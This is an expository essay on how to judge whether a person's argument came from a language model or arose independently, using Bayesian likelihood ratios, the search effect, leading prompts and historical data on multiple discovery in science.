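# Independent convergence as a confound when attributing an idea to a language model

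## What it means for an idea to come from a language model

Attributing an idea to a language model means concluding that a person took it from text the model produced, either by reading that text or by hearing its content from someone else. The usual evidence is that a model produces the same idea when asked about the same subject. This is weak evidence on its own, because people and models draw on the same texts and work on the same problems, and so often reach the same conclusion independently. The problem long predates language models. The essay *Edward Burnett Tylor* describes the Victorian anthropologist's lasting preoccupation with the customs, riddles and proverbs that distant peoples share, and with how much of the likeness came from borrowing and how much from independent invention.

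Suppose a newspaper columnist argues against making her city's buses free. She writes that the city would help poor riders more by spending fare revenue on frequent service, since a free bus that comes once an hour is little use to someone who has to get to work on time. A reader asks a chatbot "Should our city make its buses free?", gets the same argument in different words, and concludes that she got it from the chatbot.

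His hypothesis, model origin, is that the columnist got the idea from a language model's output, directly or through other people. The main rival hypothesis is independent convergence, in which two parties reach the same idea without either getting it from the other.

### Where the chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts, using an enormous body of text, until the model predicts the next word well. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes this process in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. Its training material includes public web pages, data from partners, text that users, trainers and researchers supply, and a growing amount of synthetic text from its own models. The company says the finished model keeps patterns from this material but no copies of it. The model builds a reply one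 token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing among the likely continuations.

So the chatbot's argument against free buses probably comes from things people wrote about buses. It is also likely to be a common argument. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) point out that next-word prediction favours high-probability continuations over unusual ones.

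A language model chooses among continuations partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. The frequency argument might appear in nine replies out of ten or in one out of fifty, and a reader who asked once cannot tell which. The reader needs the model rate, which is the probability that a model asked about the matter would state the idea. Estimating it requires sampling repeatedly and sorting the replies by content, because the number of different texts can be misleading. The newsletter The Signal describes a September 2025 test in which Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's model Qwen3 1,000 times. They had switched off the randomness and still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New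 York City", which are two wordings of the same fact.

### Routes to the same argument

At least six histories could lie behind the match between the column and the chatbot.

| Route | What happened with the bus column | Model origin? | Independent convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to person | The columnist asked a chatbot and used its argument | Yes | No |
| Retelling | A colleague asked a chatbot and repeated the argument to her over lunch | Yes | No |
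| Common source | She read a transit study that was also in the model's training data | No | Yes |
| Separate reasoning | She worked the argument out from the city budget; the model generated it from general patterns about costs and benefits | No | Yes |
| Person to model | Her own old blog post was in the training data | No | No |
| Same model, two people | She and a rival columnist each asked the same chatbot | Yes, for both | Only between the two columnists |

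A common source, in the wide sense, can be an earlier text, a problem or a fact. Separate reasoning is the limiting case, in which the two parties share only the problem and each reaches the conclusion without help.

Opinions can pass from a model to a person. Sourati and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) that used models deliberately set up to frame social media posts positively or negatively. Participants adopted the framing in their own responses, and their survey answers after writing with the model also shifted towards its slant.

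Retelling is harder to detect, since a columnist may hear a model's idea from someone else and never have opened a chatbot. The best measurements of this spread concern words. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that vocabulary ChatGPT favours has entered spontaneous speech on podcasts. In an accompanying experiment, people's use of words the AI had introduced rose by 36 percentage points, and they kept using those words in speech after the interaction ended. Anyone who talks to such a person is then indirectly exposed to the model's output. It is a fair guess that arguments spread the same way, though they are far harder to trace.

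Even for words, the direction of influence is uncertain. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) finds a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted spoken English after 2022, but many of those words had already been growing more common for years. One reading is that models learned a trend people had started and then amplified it. Someone who looked only at the years after 2022 would credit the models with the whole trend.

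The earlier trend is a confounder, a third factor that is tied to the supposed cause and separately makes the outcome more likely, so that the two occur together more often than the cause can explain. The columnist's case has one too. Her decision to write about bus fares makes her more likely to ask a chatbot about them, and also more likely to think of the frequency argument whether or not she asks. Across a few hundred columnists, those who had consulted a chatbot on the subject would make the argument more often than those who had not, even if no one had taken it from the chatbot. Strictly speaking, the confounder is the shared topic or the shared study. It leads to independent convergence, which looks just like copying to someone who has only the two texts.

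Ideas can also pass from writers to chatbots. OpenAI states that it may train on public blogs and forum posts. If the columnist made the frequency argument on a blog in 2019, the chatbot's version may come partly from hers. A chatbot that can search the web could also find the column the day it is published and repeat its argument to the suspicious reader, without any retraining. If the chatbot got the argument from the columnist, the two did not converge independently, but the reader who suspects that she took it from the chatbot has the direction backwards.

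Sourati and colleagues note that a few dominant models supply the same prompts and completions to millions of people. Two columnists who use the same chatbot could therefore publish the same argument in the same week without ever having spoken. Their match with each other meets the definition of independent convergence, but each one's match with the model is a case of model origin. An observer who took the second column as proof that the idea was already circulating would be counting one source twice. Francis Galton made the same objection to Tylor in 1888, after Tylor compared marriage customs across 350 cultures. Cultures that borrow from each other, or that share an ancestor, do not supply separate pieces of evidence.

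### Three claims about origin

"She got it from a chatbot" runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Transmission: the idea reached her from a model's output.
- Dependence: she would not have had the idea without the model.
- Priority: the model produced the idea before any person did.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, finds the same ambiguity in the label "AI-generated". It can mean that a text's main argument came from the machine, or that the writer could not have produced the work without AI. Schnell sees no reason for such definitions to agree.

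Transmission can occur without dependence. Suppose the columnist asks a chatbot on Monday and copies the frequency argument into her notes. On Wednesday she interviews a transport planner who makes that argument to every journalist he meets, so she would have published the same column without the chatbot. Philosophers call this pattern preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins who both aim at a dictator. The second holds fire on seeing the first pull her trigger. The first assassin caused the death, although the dictator would have died without her. The philosopher David Lewis handled such cases by tracing the chain of events that actually led to the outcome. Here the chain runs from the chatbot to the columnist's notes to the column, and does not include the planner. A chat log can establish that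 chain, but not what the interview would have supplied if she had never used the chatbot.

Dependence also comes in degrees. Lewis's version for chancy events requires only that the outcome would have been much less probable without the cause. That suits ideas better than a yes-or-no test. It also relates dependence to the unaided rate, which is the probability that a person in the relevant group would state the idea without any influence from a model. If most people who write about bus fares would make the frequency argument anyway, dependence is weak even when transmission is certain.

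Suppose that she and the chatbot both got the argument from one transit study. To test whether her idea depends on the chatbot, we should hold the past fixed and imagine only that the chatbot had not produced the argument. The study would still exist, she would still read it, and she would still have the argument. It would be a mistake to reason that the chatbot could only have failed to produce the argument if nobody had written the study, that she would then not have had the argument either, and that her idea therefore depends on the chatbot. Lewis called the first step of that reasoning a backtracking counterfactual and disallowed it.

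The reverse combination, dependence without transmission, is also possible. The chatbot might have given her an enthusiastic case for free buses, which annoyed her so much that she worked out the objection herself. She would not have written the column without the model, but the reply she read did not contain the objection. The suspicious reader, who asked later, happened to get a different reply that did.

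Priority is a separate matter. A model might have produced an argument for a stranger a month before the columnist worked it out alone, in which case the model came first but did not contribute to her idea. No model came first with the bus argument, clearly, since transport planners were making it long before chatbots existed.

It can also fail when a model's output looks new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 50 model-written research documents to 13 experts and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the sources. The experts judged that 24 percent either matched an existing method step for step or borrowed a large part from a few earlier papers, and the original authors confirmed it. None of these documents credited its source. Including cases where the original authors could not be reached raises the share to 36 percent. The sample was small and the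 systems date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, and by 2026 people and models were sometimes reaching the same new result. Still, a researcher who adopted one of the copied proposals would have gotten someone else's idea from the model.

Schnell's article shows that one of the three claims can be true when another is false. He discloses that he asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro whether anyone could ever identify an AI-written essay with certainty, and that he suggested a link to Turing's imitation game. The model connected the question to binary hypothesis testing, a branch of statistics, so by his account the claim of transmission is true. The claim of priority is false, because the central formula is, as he notes, standard in statistical decision theory. The claim of dependence is uncertain, because Schnell is a mathematical scientist who works on measurement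 and might well have found the connection himself. Probably nobody, including Schnell, can settle that now.

### Wording, ideas and paraphrase

*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation, and its prose as the words used to say it. Either can come from a person or a model, which makes four combinations. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asks AI models to judge the ideas and the prose separately.

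This distinction came up at two newspapers in August 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* published a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising the US treasury secretary, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, rated it entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller says in NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, though he denied that AI wrote the whole thing and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. The paper's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, replied that what matters is whether a piece reflects "an author's original argument", and that nobody could doubt this was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Originality and sincerity are different standards, because a person can sincerely hold an opinion that he first read in a model's output. The same month, the *Financial Times* added a note to a column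 by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, explaining that AI had condensed his longer draft. If so, a model contributed to the prose but not necessarily to the argument.

If the reader is right, the bus column is the opposite case, in which a person's words express a model's argument. Text detectors do badly here because they work from the wording. Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer science graduate students and faculty write 50 stories from outlines of stories by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, without seeing the originals. The text detector Pangram flagged all of the AI originals but only 8 percent of the human retellings, and the researchers attributed those flags to character names typical of AI fiction, such as Mara. Their own detector, which compares outlines instead of sentences, flagged 68 percent of the retellings. With only 50 stories, that figure is uncertain (54 to 79 percent),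 but the gap between the two detectors is much larger than the uncertainty.

Milder rewriting reduces detection accuracy less. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten texts, cites a test by Mady and colleagues in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers without changing their content lowered detectors' accuracy by about 12 to 13 points. A columnist who reads a reply and writes her piece from memory the next morning is closer to the case of the storytellers than to the rewriting in that test.

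When a columnist puts an idea in her own words, a reader who suspects it came from a language model can compare only the content, and writers often arrive at the same content independently. A shared twenty-word sentence almost certainly has a common source, but two writers may each decide on their own that a city should spend its money on more frequent buses. The strength of a match in content as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the match is if the columnist got the idea from a model than if she did not.

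## Weighing a match with probabilities

The probability that the columnist got her argument from a chatbot depends on both the likelihood ratio and how often columnists get arguments from chatbots. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

### Bayes' rule applied to origin

Imagine a large pile of essays on whether a city should make its buses free. Some of the writers took their main argument from a model, and some of the essays argue that frequent service would help poor riders more. To find the share of the pile that fits both descriptions, take the share with model origin and multiply it by the fraction of those essays that make the frequency argument. Or take the share that makes the frequency argument and multiply it by the fraction of those essays that came from a model. Both routes lead to the same number. With a vertical bar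 for "given":

P(model origin | match) × P(match) = P(match | model origin) × P(model origin)

An equation of the same form holds for the essays without model origin. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(match) and leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 percent gives odds of 1 to 9 and 95 percent gives 19 to 1. The prior odds are the odds of model origin before anyone considers the idea's content, and the posterior odds take the match into account.

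Alan Turing used this rule for codebreaking in the Second World War. The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing called the multiplier the factor in favour of a hypothesis. Turing worked with its logarithm, which let his team add up clues instead of multiplying them. Good calls this logarithm the weight of evidence, a phrase the philosopher C. S. Peirce had used in 1878. Turing measured it in decibans, with a ratio of 10 worth 10 decibans and a ratio of 2 worth about 3. Good thought one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest change in the weight of evidence that a person can perceive.

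Good argues in a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, that the weight of a piece of evidence depends only on its probability if the accused is guilty and its probability if the accused is innocent. An uncanny feeling about a match between a column and a chatbot's reply is therefore useful only if it reflects those two probabilities.

### What goes into each term

The prior odds begin with exposure. Suppose that 40 percent of writers on bus fares asked a chatbot or heard its answer from someone who had, and that a quarter of those built their piece on an argument they got that way. Then 10 percent of all the writers took their argument from a model. (These figures are invented, like the others about buses below.)

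The prior still depends on which writers are counted. Good raises the same difficulty about trials, where the initial probability of guilt is much smaller for a random person in the world than for someone who lives in the village where the crime took place. The columnist belongs to several groups, such as newspaper columnists, transport specialists and people who write to a tight deadline, and each would give a different prior. Whichever group the reader picks, raising the prior because the column sounded like a chatbot would count the match twice, since the likelihood ratio already includes it.

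The numerator of the likelihood ratio, P(match | model origin), is the model rate multiplied by the chance that the argument reaches the writer's text in recognizable form. A chatbot's reply may list five arguments, and the writer may use only one. If a colleague passes the reply on over lunch, "spend the money on frequency" may become "free buses are a waste of money", which no longer matches. With a model rate of 0.3 and a 50% chance that the argument stays recognizable, P(match | model origin) is 0.15.

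The denominator, P(match | no model origin), is usually the unaided rate, which covers ideas writers get from transit studies, planners and other columnists as well as those they work out themselves. The unaided rate doesn't apply if the chatbot found the column on the web, and the match then provides almost no evidence.

### How large the ratio has to be

If 10 percent of writers took their argument from a model, a reader who wants to be 95 percent confident that a particular writer did so needs a likelihood ratio of 19 × 9 = 171, or about 22 decibans, to move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 19 to 1. If the model rate is 0.3 and the argument always survives, the unaided rate can be at most 0.3 ÷ 171, or about 0.00175, which is one writer in 570.

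Counting essays confirms the result. Out of 100,000 essays, 10,000 have an argument from a model, and 30 percent of those, or 3,000, make the argument in question. Among the other 90,000 essays, 0.175 percent also make it, or about 158. So 95 percent of the 3,158 matching essays have an argument that came from a model.

The frequency argument is far more common than that. If 20 percent of unaided writers make it, it appears in 18,000 of their essays, alongside the 3,000 from the model. The match then raises the probability of model origin from 10 percent to about 14 percent, a gain of less than 2 decibans.

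A stranger column could reach the threshold. Suppose that the columnist had proposed free buses funded by an auction of kerbside parking permits, that the model rate for this proposal is 0.3, and that one unaided writer in 570 comes up with it. The reader would then have his 95 percent, provided that the 10 percent prior is right. Making the prior odds ten times higher or lower changes what he needs by the same factor:

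| Prior odds | Essays with model origin | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% | Highest unaided rate | Matches from the model, per 100,000 essays | Matches without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 90 | 1.1% | 1,710 | 0.000175 | 330 | 17 |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 171 | 0.00175 | 3,000 | 158 |
| 10 to 9 | 52.6% | 17.1 | 0.0175 | 15,789 | 831 |

If the parking proposal's ratio stays at 171 and only the prior changes, the posterior ranges from 66 percent at the lowest prior to 99.5 percent at the highest. Two people who agree on how rare the proposal is can therefore still disagree about the columnist if one of them thinks hardly any columnists use chatbots.

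The unaided rate matters just as much, and a single human source can change it quickly. If 1 percent of writers heard a podcast guest propose the parking auction and half of them repeated it, the unaided rate would rise from 0.00175 to about 0.0067, and the posterior would fall from 95 to 83 percent.

### Leaving out the unaided rate

If the frequency argument appears in nine of the model's replies out of ten and the unaided rate is 20 percent, the likelihood ratio is only 4.5 and the posterior is 33 percent. The easiest mistake is to consider only the model's rate and conclude that the columnist very probably got the argument from the model. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this confusion in a public lecture on PBS Wisconsin. If gremlins were bowling in the attic, noises from the attic would be very probable, but hearing noises does not make gremlins probable.

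Setting the alternative's likelihood to zero is worse than neglecting it, because the likelihood ratio becomes infinite and any prior above zero then leads to certainty. In one test, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked two older models for the likelihood that a doctor would perform surgery and the likelihood that a nurse would. GPT-4o put the nurse's likelihood at exactly zero 99.3 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so every time, which made the ratio infinite. Saying "No human would have thought of that" about an argument likewise sets the likelihood of independent convergence to zero.

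People who remember the unaided rate can still misread it. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2018), from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, describes how a prosecutor takes the tiny chance that a random person would match the criminal's description and presents it as the chance that the defendant is innocent. The same mistake with the parking column would be to say there is only a 0.175 percent chance that its writer thought of the idea without a model. Counting the essays gives a chance of 158 in 3,158, or 5 percent, which is nearly thirty times higher.

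Matching ideas may also have arisen independently, so a match is more like a suspicious cluster of hospital deaths than an ordinary murder. In an ordinary murder case, investigators know that someone killed the victim. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) deals with cases in which a cluster of deaths has raised suspicion of a nurse or doctor, and investigators must first ask whether the deaths could plausibly have happened without any crime.

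### The search effect

Suppose that instead of suspecting one columnist, the reader compares 2,000 columns with a chatbot's replies, finds one that proposes the parking auction, and publishes that match. Even if none of the 2,000 columnists took anything from a model, he should expect about 3.5 such matches, and he has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one.

*Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (Pawitan, 2021) explains the problem using a card trick. A magician sets one card aside, face down, and asks a spectator to name a card, say the ten of diamonds. People are impressed if the hidden card is the ten of diamonds, because the chance of that was 1 in 52, but not if the magician looks through the deck until he finds it.

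Police do something similar when they have no suspect and run a DNA profile from a crime scene through a database. Statisticians disagree about how strong the evidence from a match then is. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended dividing the likelihood ratio by the size of the database. With 14 million profiles, that would remove most of the strength of the evidence. Most Bayesian statisticians reply that the committee's ratio concerns whether *somebody* in the database left the sample, whereas a court has to decide about one person. In their view the search even strengthens the case against that person a little, since it has ruled out everyone else in the database. Pawitan takes a position between the two, deriving the same likelihood ratio as for a suspect the police already had and putting any doubt about whether the database contains the culprit in the prior.

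Pawitan's answer also applies fairly well to ideas. If 10 percent of the 2,000 columnists took their argument from a model, the search should find about 60 parking proposals from the model and 3 from unaided writers, so each match is still 95 percent likely to have come from the model. If only one columnist in a thousand did, the search should find 0.6 from the model and 3.5 from unaided writers, and the probability for each match drops to 15 percent. The search misleads a reader who takes a prior that suited one well-chosen suspect and applies it to everyone in the archive. The Bayesians' extra point, that clearing the other suspects implicates whoever remains, does not apply to ideas. It depends on one person having left the blood at the scene, whereas any number of columnists can use a chatbot.

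Whether anyone in the archive used a model is a separate question. *Forensic Identification* (2012) shows that, when everyone in a database is equally likely to be the source, a search supports the source being in the database only if the average likelihood ratio over all the people searched is above one. A column without the parking proposal has a ratio of about 0.70, since a writer who used the model would have had a 30 percent chance of making that proposal. One match at 171 and 1,999 non-matches at 0.70 average 0.79. A single parking proposal among 2,000 columns is therefore slight evidence that none of the columnists got an argument from the model, rather than exactly one.

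Turing noticed that the factor in favour of a false hypothesis is, on average, exactly 1, which Good calls curious. A columnist who used no model has a small chance of a ratio of 171 and a large chance of 0.70, and these average to 1 when weighted by their probabilities. Someone who reports only the striking matches leaves out the 0.70s, so the reported ratios no longer average 1.

A reader can also search for matches within a single column. If it contains thirty separate claims, and each has a 2 percent chance of resembling something in a pile of chatbot replies, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one will. In *Parallelomania*, Sandmel uses the title word for a habit among biblical scholars of first exaggerating the similarity between passages and then describing how one derives from the other, as if the direction of borrowing were settled. His example is a list of supposed parallels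 between Paul and the Book of Wisdom. A French critic denied that the passages were truly parallel, that there was any direct literary connection, and that Paul had copied. The best protection is probably to write down the idea, and what would count as a match, before looking at the model's replies.

### Leading prompts

The model rate in the formula is the rate under the prompt the writer would have used. A suspicious reader tends to use a different one. If he types "Couldn't a city pay for free buses by auctioning parking permits?", the chatbot may well develop the proposal 95 times out of 100. If he asks only whether the city should make its buses free, it might come up with the auction 5 times out of 100. With an unaided rate of 0.00175 and a 10 percent prior, the posterior is 98 percent for the leading prompt and 76 percent for the ordinary one.

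The leading prompt is also wrong because it contains the idea. A columnist who typed it already had the idea, so a chatbot that agreed with her would not be its origin.

Repeating an ordinary prompt until the proposal appears has much the same effect as leading the model. If the model produces the proposal 5 percent of the time, twenty attempts give a 64 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A reader who then shows a screenshot of the successful attempt has searched the model the way others search archives, and he needs to report all twenty attempts.

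### Common causes and likelihoods

The philosophical case for treating a match as evidence goes back to Hans Reichenbach's posthumous *The Direction of Time* (1956). Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, quotes his short version, "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". For example, when both lamps in a room go out at once, we look for a blown fuse, because two bulbs are unlikely to fail together.

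The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states the principle formally. If two events, A and B, occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C makes each of them more probable and "screens off" one from the other, which means that for someone who already knows whether C happened, learning about A does not change the probability of B.

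Reichenbach illustrated this with a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted 10 percent of the time, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it is not. Both are then ill on 7.3 percent of nights, compared with 2.9 percent if their illnesses were unrelated. Yet when both are ill on a given night, the probability that the food was tainted is only 88 percent. The prior odds are 1 to 9, as they were for the bus essays, and the likelihood ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.01 = 64, so by Bayes' rule there is still about one chance in eight that the food was fine and both actors fell ill by coincidence. According to the entry, the principle concerns kinds of event that go together over many occasions. It does not establish what happened on a particular night, or to a particular columnist. It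 also cannot distinguish between copying from a chatbot, copying by a chatbot and a common source, since all three satisfy the principle.

According to *Ockham's Razors*, a set of seminar slides on Sober's book of that name, Sober doubts that Reichenbach's "must exist" holds in general. He prefers to compare how probable the rival hypotheses make the evidence. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, apply this comparison to Darwin's question of when a similarity between two species shows that they had a common ancestor. They start from the law of likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much.

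If the two species split from their ancestor very recently, the ratio for a trait they share is about 1/p, where p is the probability that a species has the trait. A trait with p = 0.01 has a ratio of about 100. The ratio falls as the lineages change, and equals 1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−2rt), where t is the time since the split and r is the rate of change. When e^(−2rt) has fallen to 0.1, the ratio for the same trait is only about 11. Retelling probably weakens the evidence from a shared argument in a similar way.

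Darwin held that adaptive similarities are almost worthless as evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish, for example, have the same streamlined shape because it suits swimming. The frequency argument is a little like this, since anyone who thinks competently about a bus budget is likely to arrive at it. But Sober and Steel don't accept Darwin's claim as a general rule. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code for the same purpose, and biologists count this as strong evidence of common ancestry, presumably because other codes would have worked too. Likewise, the parking auction might be a sensible way to pay for buses and still be strong evidence, if there are dozens of equally sensible ways and unaided writers vary widely in which they propose.

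A similarity can be evidence against a common cause. In his lecture, Sober imagines a gene that leaves its carriers with very little chance of having children. Two people who both carry it are less likely to be siblings, because their parents would have had to have two children despite that low chance. The same is true whenever people make an argument more often than models do. Suppose 10 percent of unaided columnists say that the transport minister should resign, and a cautious chatbot says so in 2 percent of its replies. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2. If the probability that a model was the source was 10 percent beforehand, finding that demand in a column lowers it to about 2 percent.

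### Working without exact numbers

This method requires probabilities that nobody knows. Researchers have counted how often scientists make the same discovery independently, but there is no record of what columnists would have written without chatbots, and writers who use a model have reasons not to admit it. Sober makes a similar complaint about some uses of Bayesian reasoning in physics. One can count the share of sailboats on a lake that are red, but he sees no comparable way to justify the probabilities that some physicists assign to the adjustable part of a theory of gravity. He also rejects treating ignorance as a reason to assign equal probabilities, which here would mean starting from 50 percent.

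Pawitan also worries about using group figures against individuals. Even if 60 percent of self-employed businessmen cheat on their taxes, no judge would convict one of them on that basis. The same objection applies to a prior drawn from columnists in general, and a reader who intends to accuse a columnist should want much better evidence about her.

I think the objection succeeds against anyone who reports a posterior of 95.0 percent, but much less against the method.

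Good regarded probabilities with an upper and a lower value as more fundamental than exact ones, which he used mainly for simplicity. He also thought that people often find it easier to judge the ratio of two probabilities directly than to estimate each one. For example, someone may be fairly sure that chatbots make a particular argument about twice as often as columnists do without being able to estimate how often either makes it.

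Wide ranges are enough to settle the case of the original bus column. If the prior is between 2 and 50 percent, the model rate between 0.3 and 0.9, and the unaided rate between 0.1 and 0.4, then the posterior is between 1.5 and 90 percent. The match therefore cannot justify 95 percent confidence in attributing the idea to a model.

Ranges can also settle a case in favor of model origin. Suppose the parking auction appears in 40 of 100 replies to an ordinary prompt, which makes a model rate below 0.3 implausible, and in none of 10,000 essays on free buses written before chatbots existed. If more than 3 in 10,000 unaided writers proposed it, a sample of that size would contain at least one example more than 95 percent of the time. With 0.3 and 0.0003 as bounds, the likelihood ratio is at least 1,000. If 2 percent of comparable writers took their argument from a model, the probability of model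 origin is then at least 95 percent. This estimate is weakest where it relies on old essays, which would not reflect a more recent source, such as a think tank that proposed the auction last spring.

If the reader has only 300 old essays and none contains a match, the upper bound on the unaided rate is about 1 percent and the likelihood ratio is at least 30. A 10 percent prior then gives a posterior of at least 77 percent, so the columnist probably got the proposal from a model. To lower the bound to 0.175 percent, the reader would need about 1,700 essays without a match.

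## How often people reach the same idea independently

Old essays can show how often people reach the same idea without a chatbot, but only for questions that many people wrote about before chatbots existed. The record is longer in science and invention, where historians and sociologists call it multiple discovery when two or more people independently make the same finding or invention. Their estimates of how often this happens range from 0.02 percent of patent applications to, in principle, every scientific discovery, mostly because they counted different things.

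### Lists of famous cases

Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications for the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had assembled 264 cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, includes similar discoveries made years apart as well as simultaneous ones, if the later scientist did not know of the earlier work. He also points out that several people reached the idea of multiple discovery independently, including Macaulay, Engels, Einstein and the editorial writers of the London *Times*.

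Merton drew a much stronger conclusion from such cases, hypothesizing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, singletons, his term for discoveries made by only one person, are the ones that need explaining. He cited Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. Brooke explains in the *London Review of Books* that Merton also took researchers' anxiety about being first as a sign that other people would have made the singleton discoveries too if nobody had forestalled them.

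A list of cases can't show how often people reach the same idea independently, because it has no denominator. Merton himself noted that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, adds that the lists leave out every idea that only one person had, so they show only that convergence is possible. The encyclopedia entry *Multiple Discovery* (2026) also reports that critics say some of the cases fit the label much less well on close inspection.

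### The Poisson model

A list of multiples can still yield a rate if some formula connects the discoveries that two people made with those that one person made or nobody did. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when there are many independent chances for it. If μ is the average number of people who make each possible discovery, the probability that exactly k people make a particular one is

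P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are within reach and μ is 1. The formula predicts that nobody will make 368 of them, one person will make each of another 368, two people will make each of 184, and three or more will make each of the remaining 80. Of the 632 discoveries that anyone makes, 264 are multiples, which is 42 percent. (That this equals the number of cases Merton collected is a coincidence.)

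In *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his own papers, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton credits the model to the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. In 1978 Simonton found that it accounted for almost all the variation in the relative numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more discoverers, both in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. A year later he compared three explanations of multiples, using 579 cases and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained them best, followed by the zeitgeist (the idea that discoveries are "in the air") and then individual genius.

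A good fit to the Poisson model counts against Merton's conclusion that discoveries are inevitable, because the same value of μ that produces 264 multiples also leaves 368 discoveries that nobody makes. Simonton therefore argued that scientific progress is largely indeterminate.

The fit is weaker evidence about the rate. In the model, the ratio of triplets (discoveries made by three people) to doublets (those made by two) is μ/3, so a list with one triplet for every three doublets implies that μ is 1. But Simonton also concluded that the lists may miss a great many multiples, especially those with few contributors. If a list contains every triplet but only half of the doublets, the true ratio is one to six, μ is 0.5, and multiples make up 23 percent of discoveries instead of 42 percent.

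### Scientists who were not first

A better method is to take ordinary research projects and count how many somebody else completed first. In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. His *Competition in Science* (1974) reports that more than 60 percent of them had been beaten to publishing a discovery at least once in their careers. Clancy highlights a more useful result, that 1.2 percent said this had already happened to the project they were then working on. If the average respondent was halfway through, the risk is about 2.5 percent per project. The two results are compatible, since a scientist who runs that risk on each of 39 projects has a 63 percent chance of being beaten at least once.

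Hagstrom had to rely on what scientists told him, and scientists have a stake in who had an idea first. Merton gives the surgeon William Halsted as an example. A biographer described Halsted as indifferent to priority, but about twenty pages later quoted a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated all of another doctor's work by five or six years.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) avoids this problem by using records from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to deposit a structure there before publication. The archive keeps the deposit secret until the paper is published, usually for two to six months, and releases it after a year if no paper appears. When two teams deposit structures of the same protein before either structure becomes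 public, neither can have copied the other's from the archive. Hill and Stein call this a race. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 percent.

In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University each worked out how the enzyme P450cam binds to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine but deposited its structure in April 2013, a week after Irvine. Irvine's structure became public that June, while Leiden's paper was still under review. The Leiden team added a note that the position Irvine had found was "essentially identical with ours".

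These records can also be used to test the Poisson model on cases that aren't famous. Hill and Stein report that 5.6 percent of the races had three or more competitors, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.17 in the model. About 8 percent of solved structures should then have had at least two independent solvers. The archive sorts its proteins into 30,153 groups of similar ones, so with 1,611 races the actual figure appears to be nearer 5 percent, although the groups are not limited to the same years. We would expect the model to overestimate like this if some proteins attract far more teams than others, because three-way races come mostly from the popular ones. Lists of famous discoveries are probably even more biased in this way.

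The structural biologists expected much more competition than the records show. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them how likely a rival was to publish first while their own paper was between submission and publication. The average answer was 27 percent, but the recorded rate was about 3 percent. Scientists' worries about priority are therefore poor evidence for Merton's claim that most singletons are forestalled multiples.

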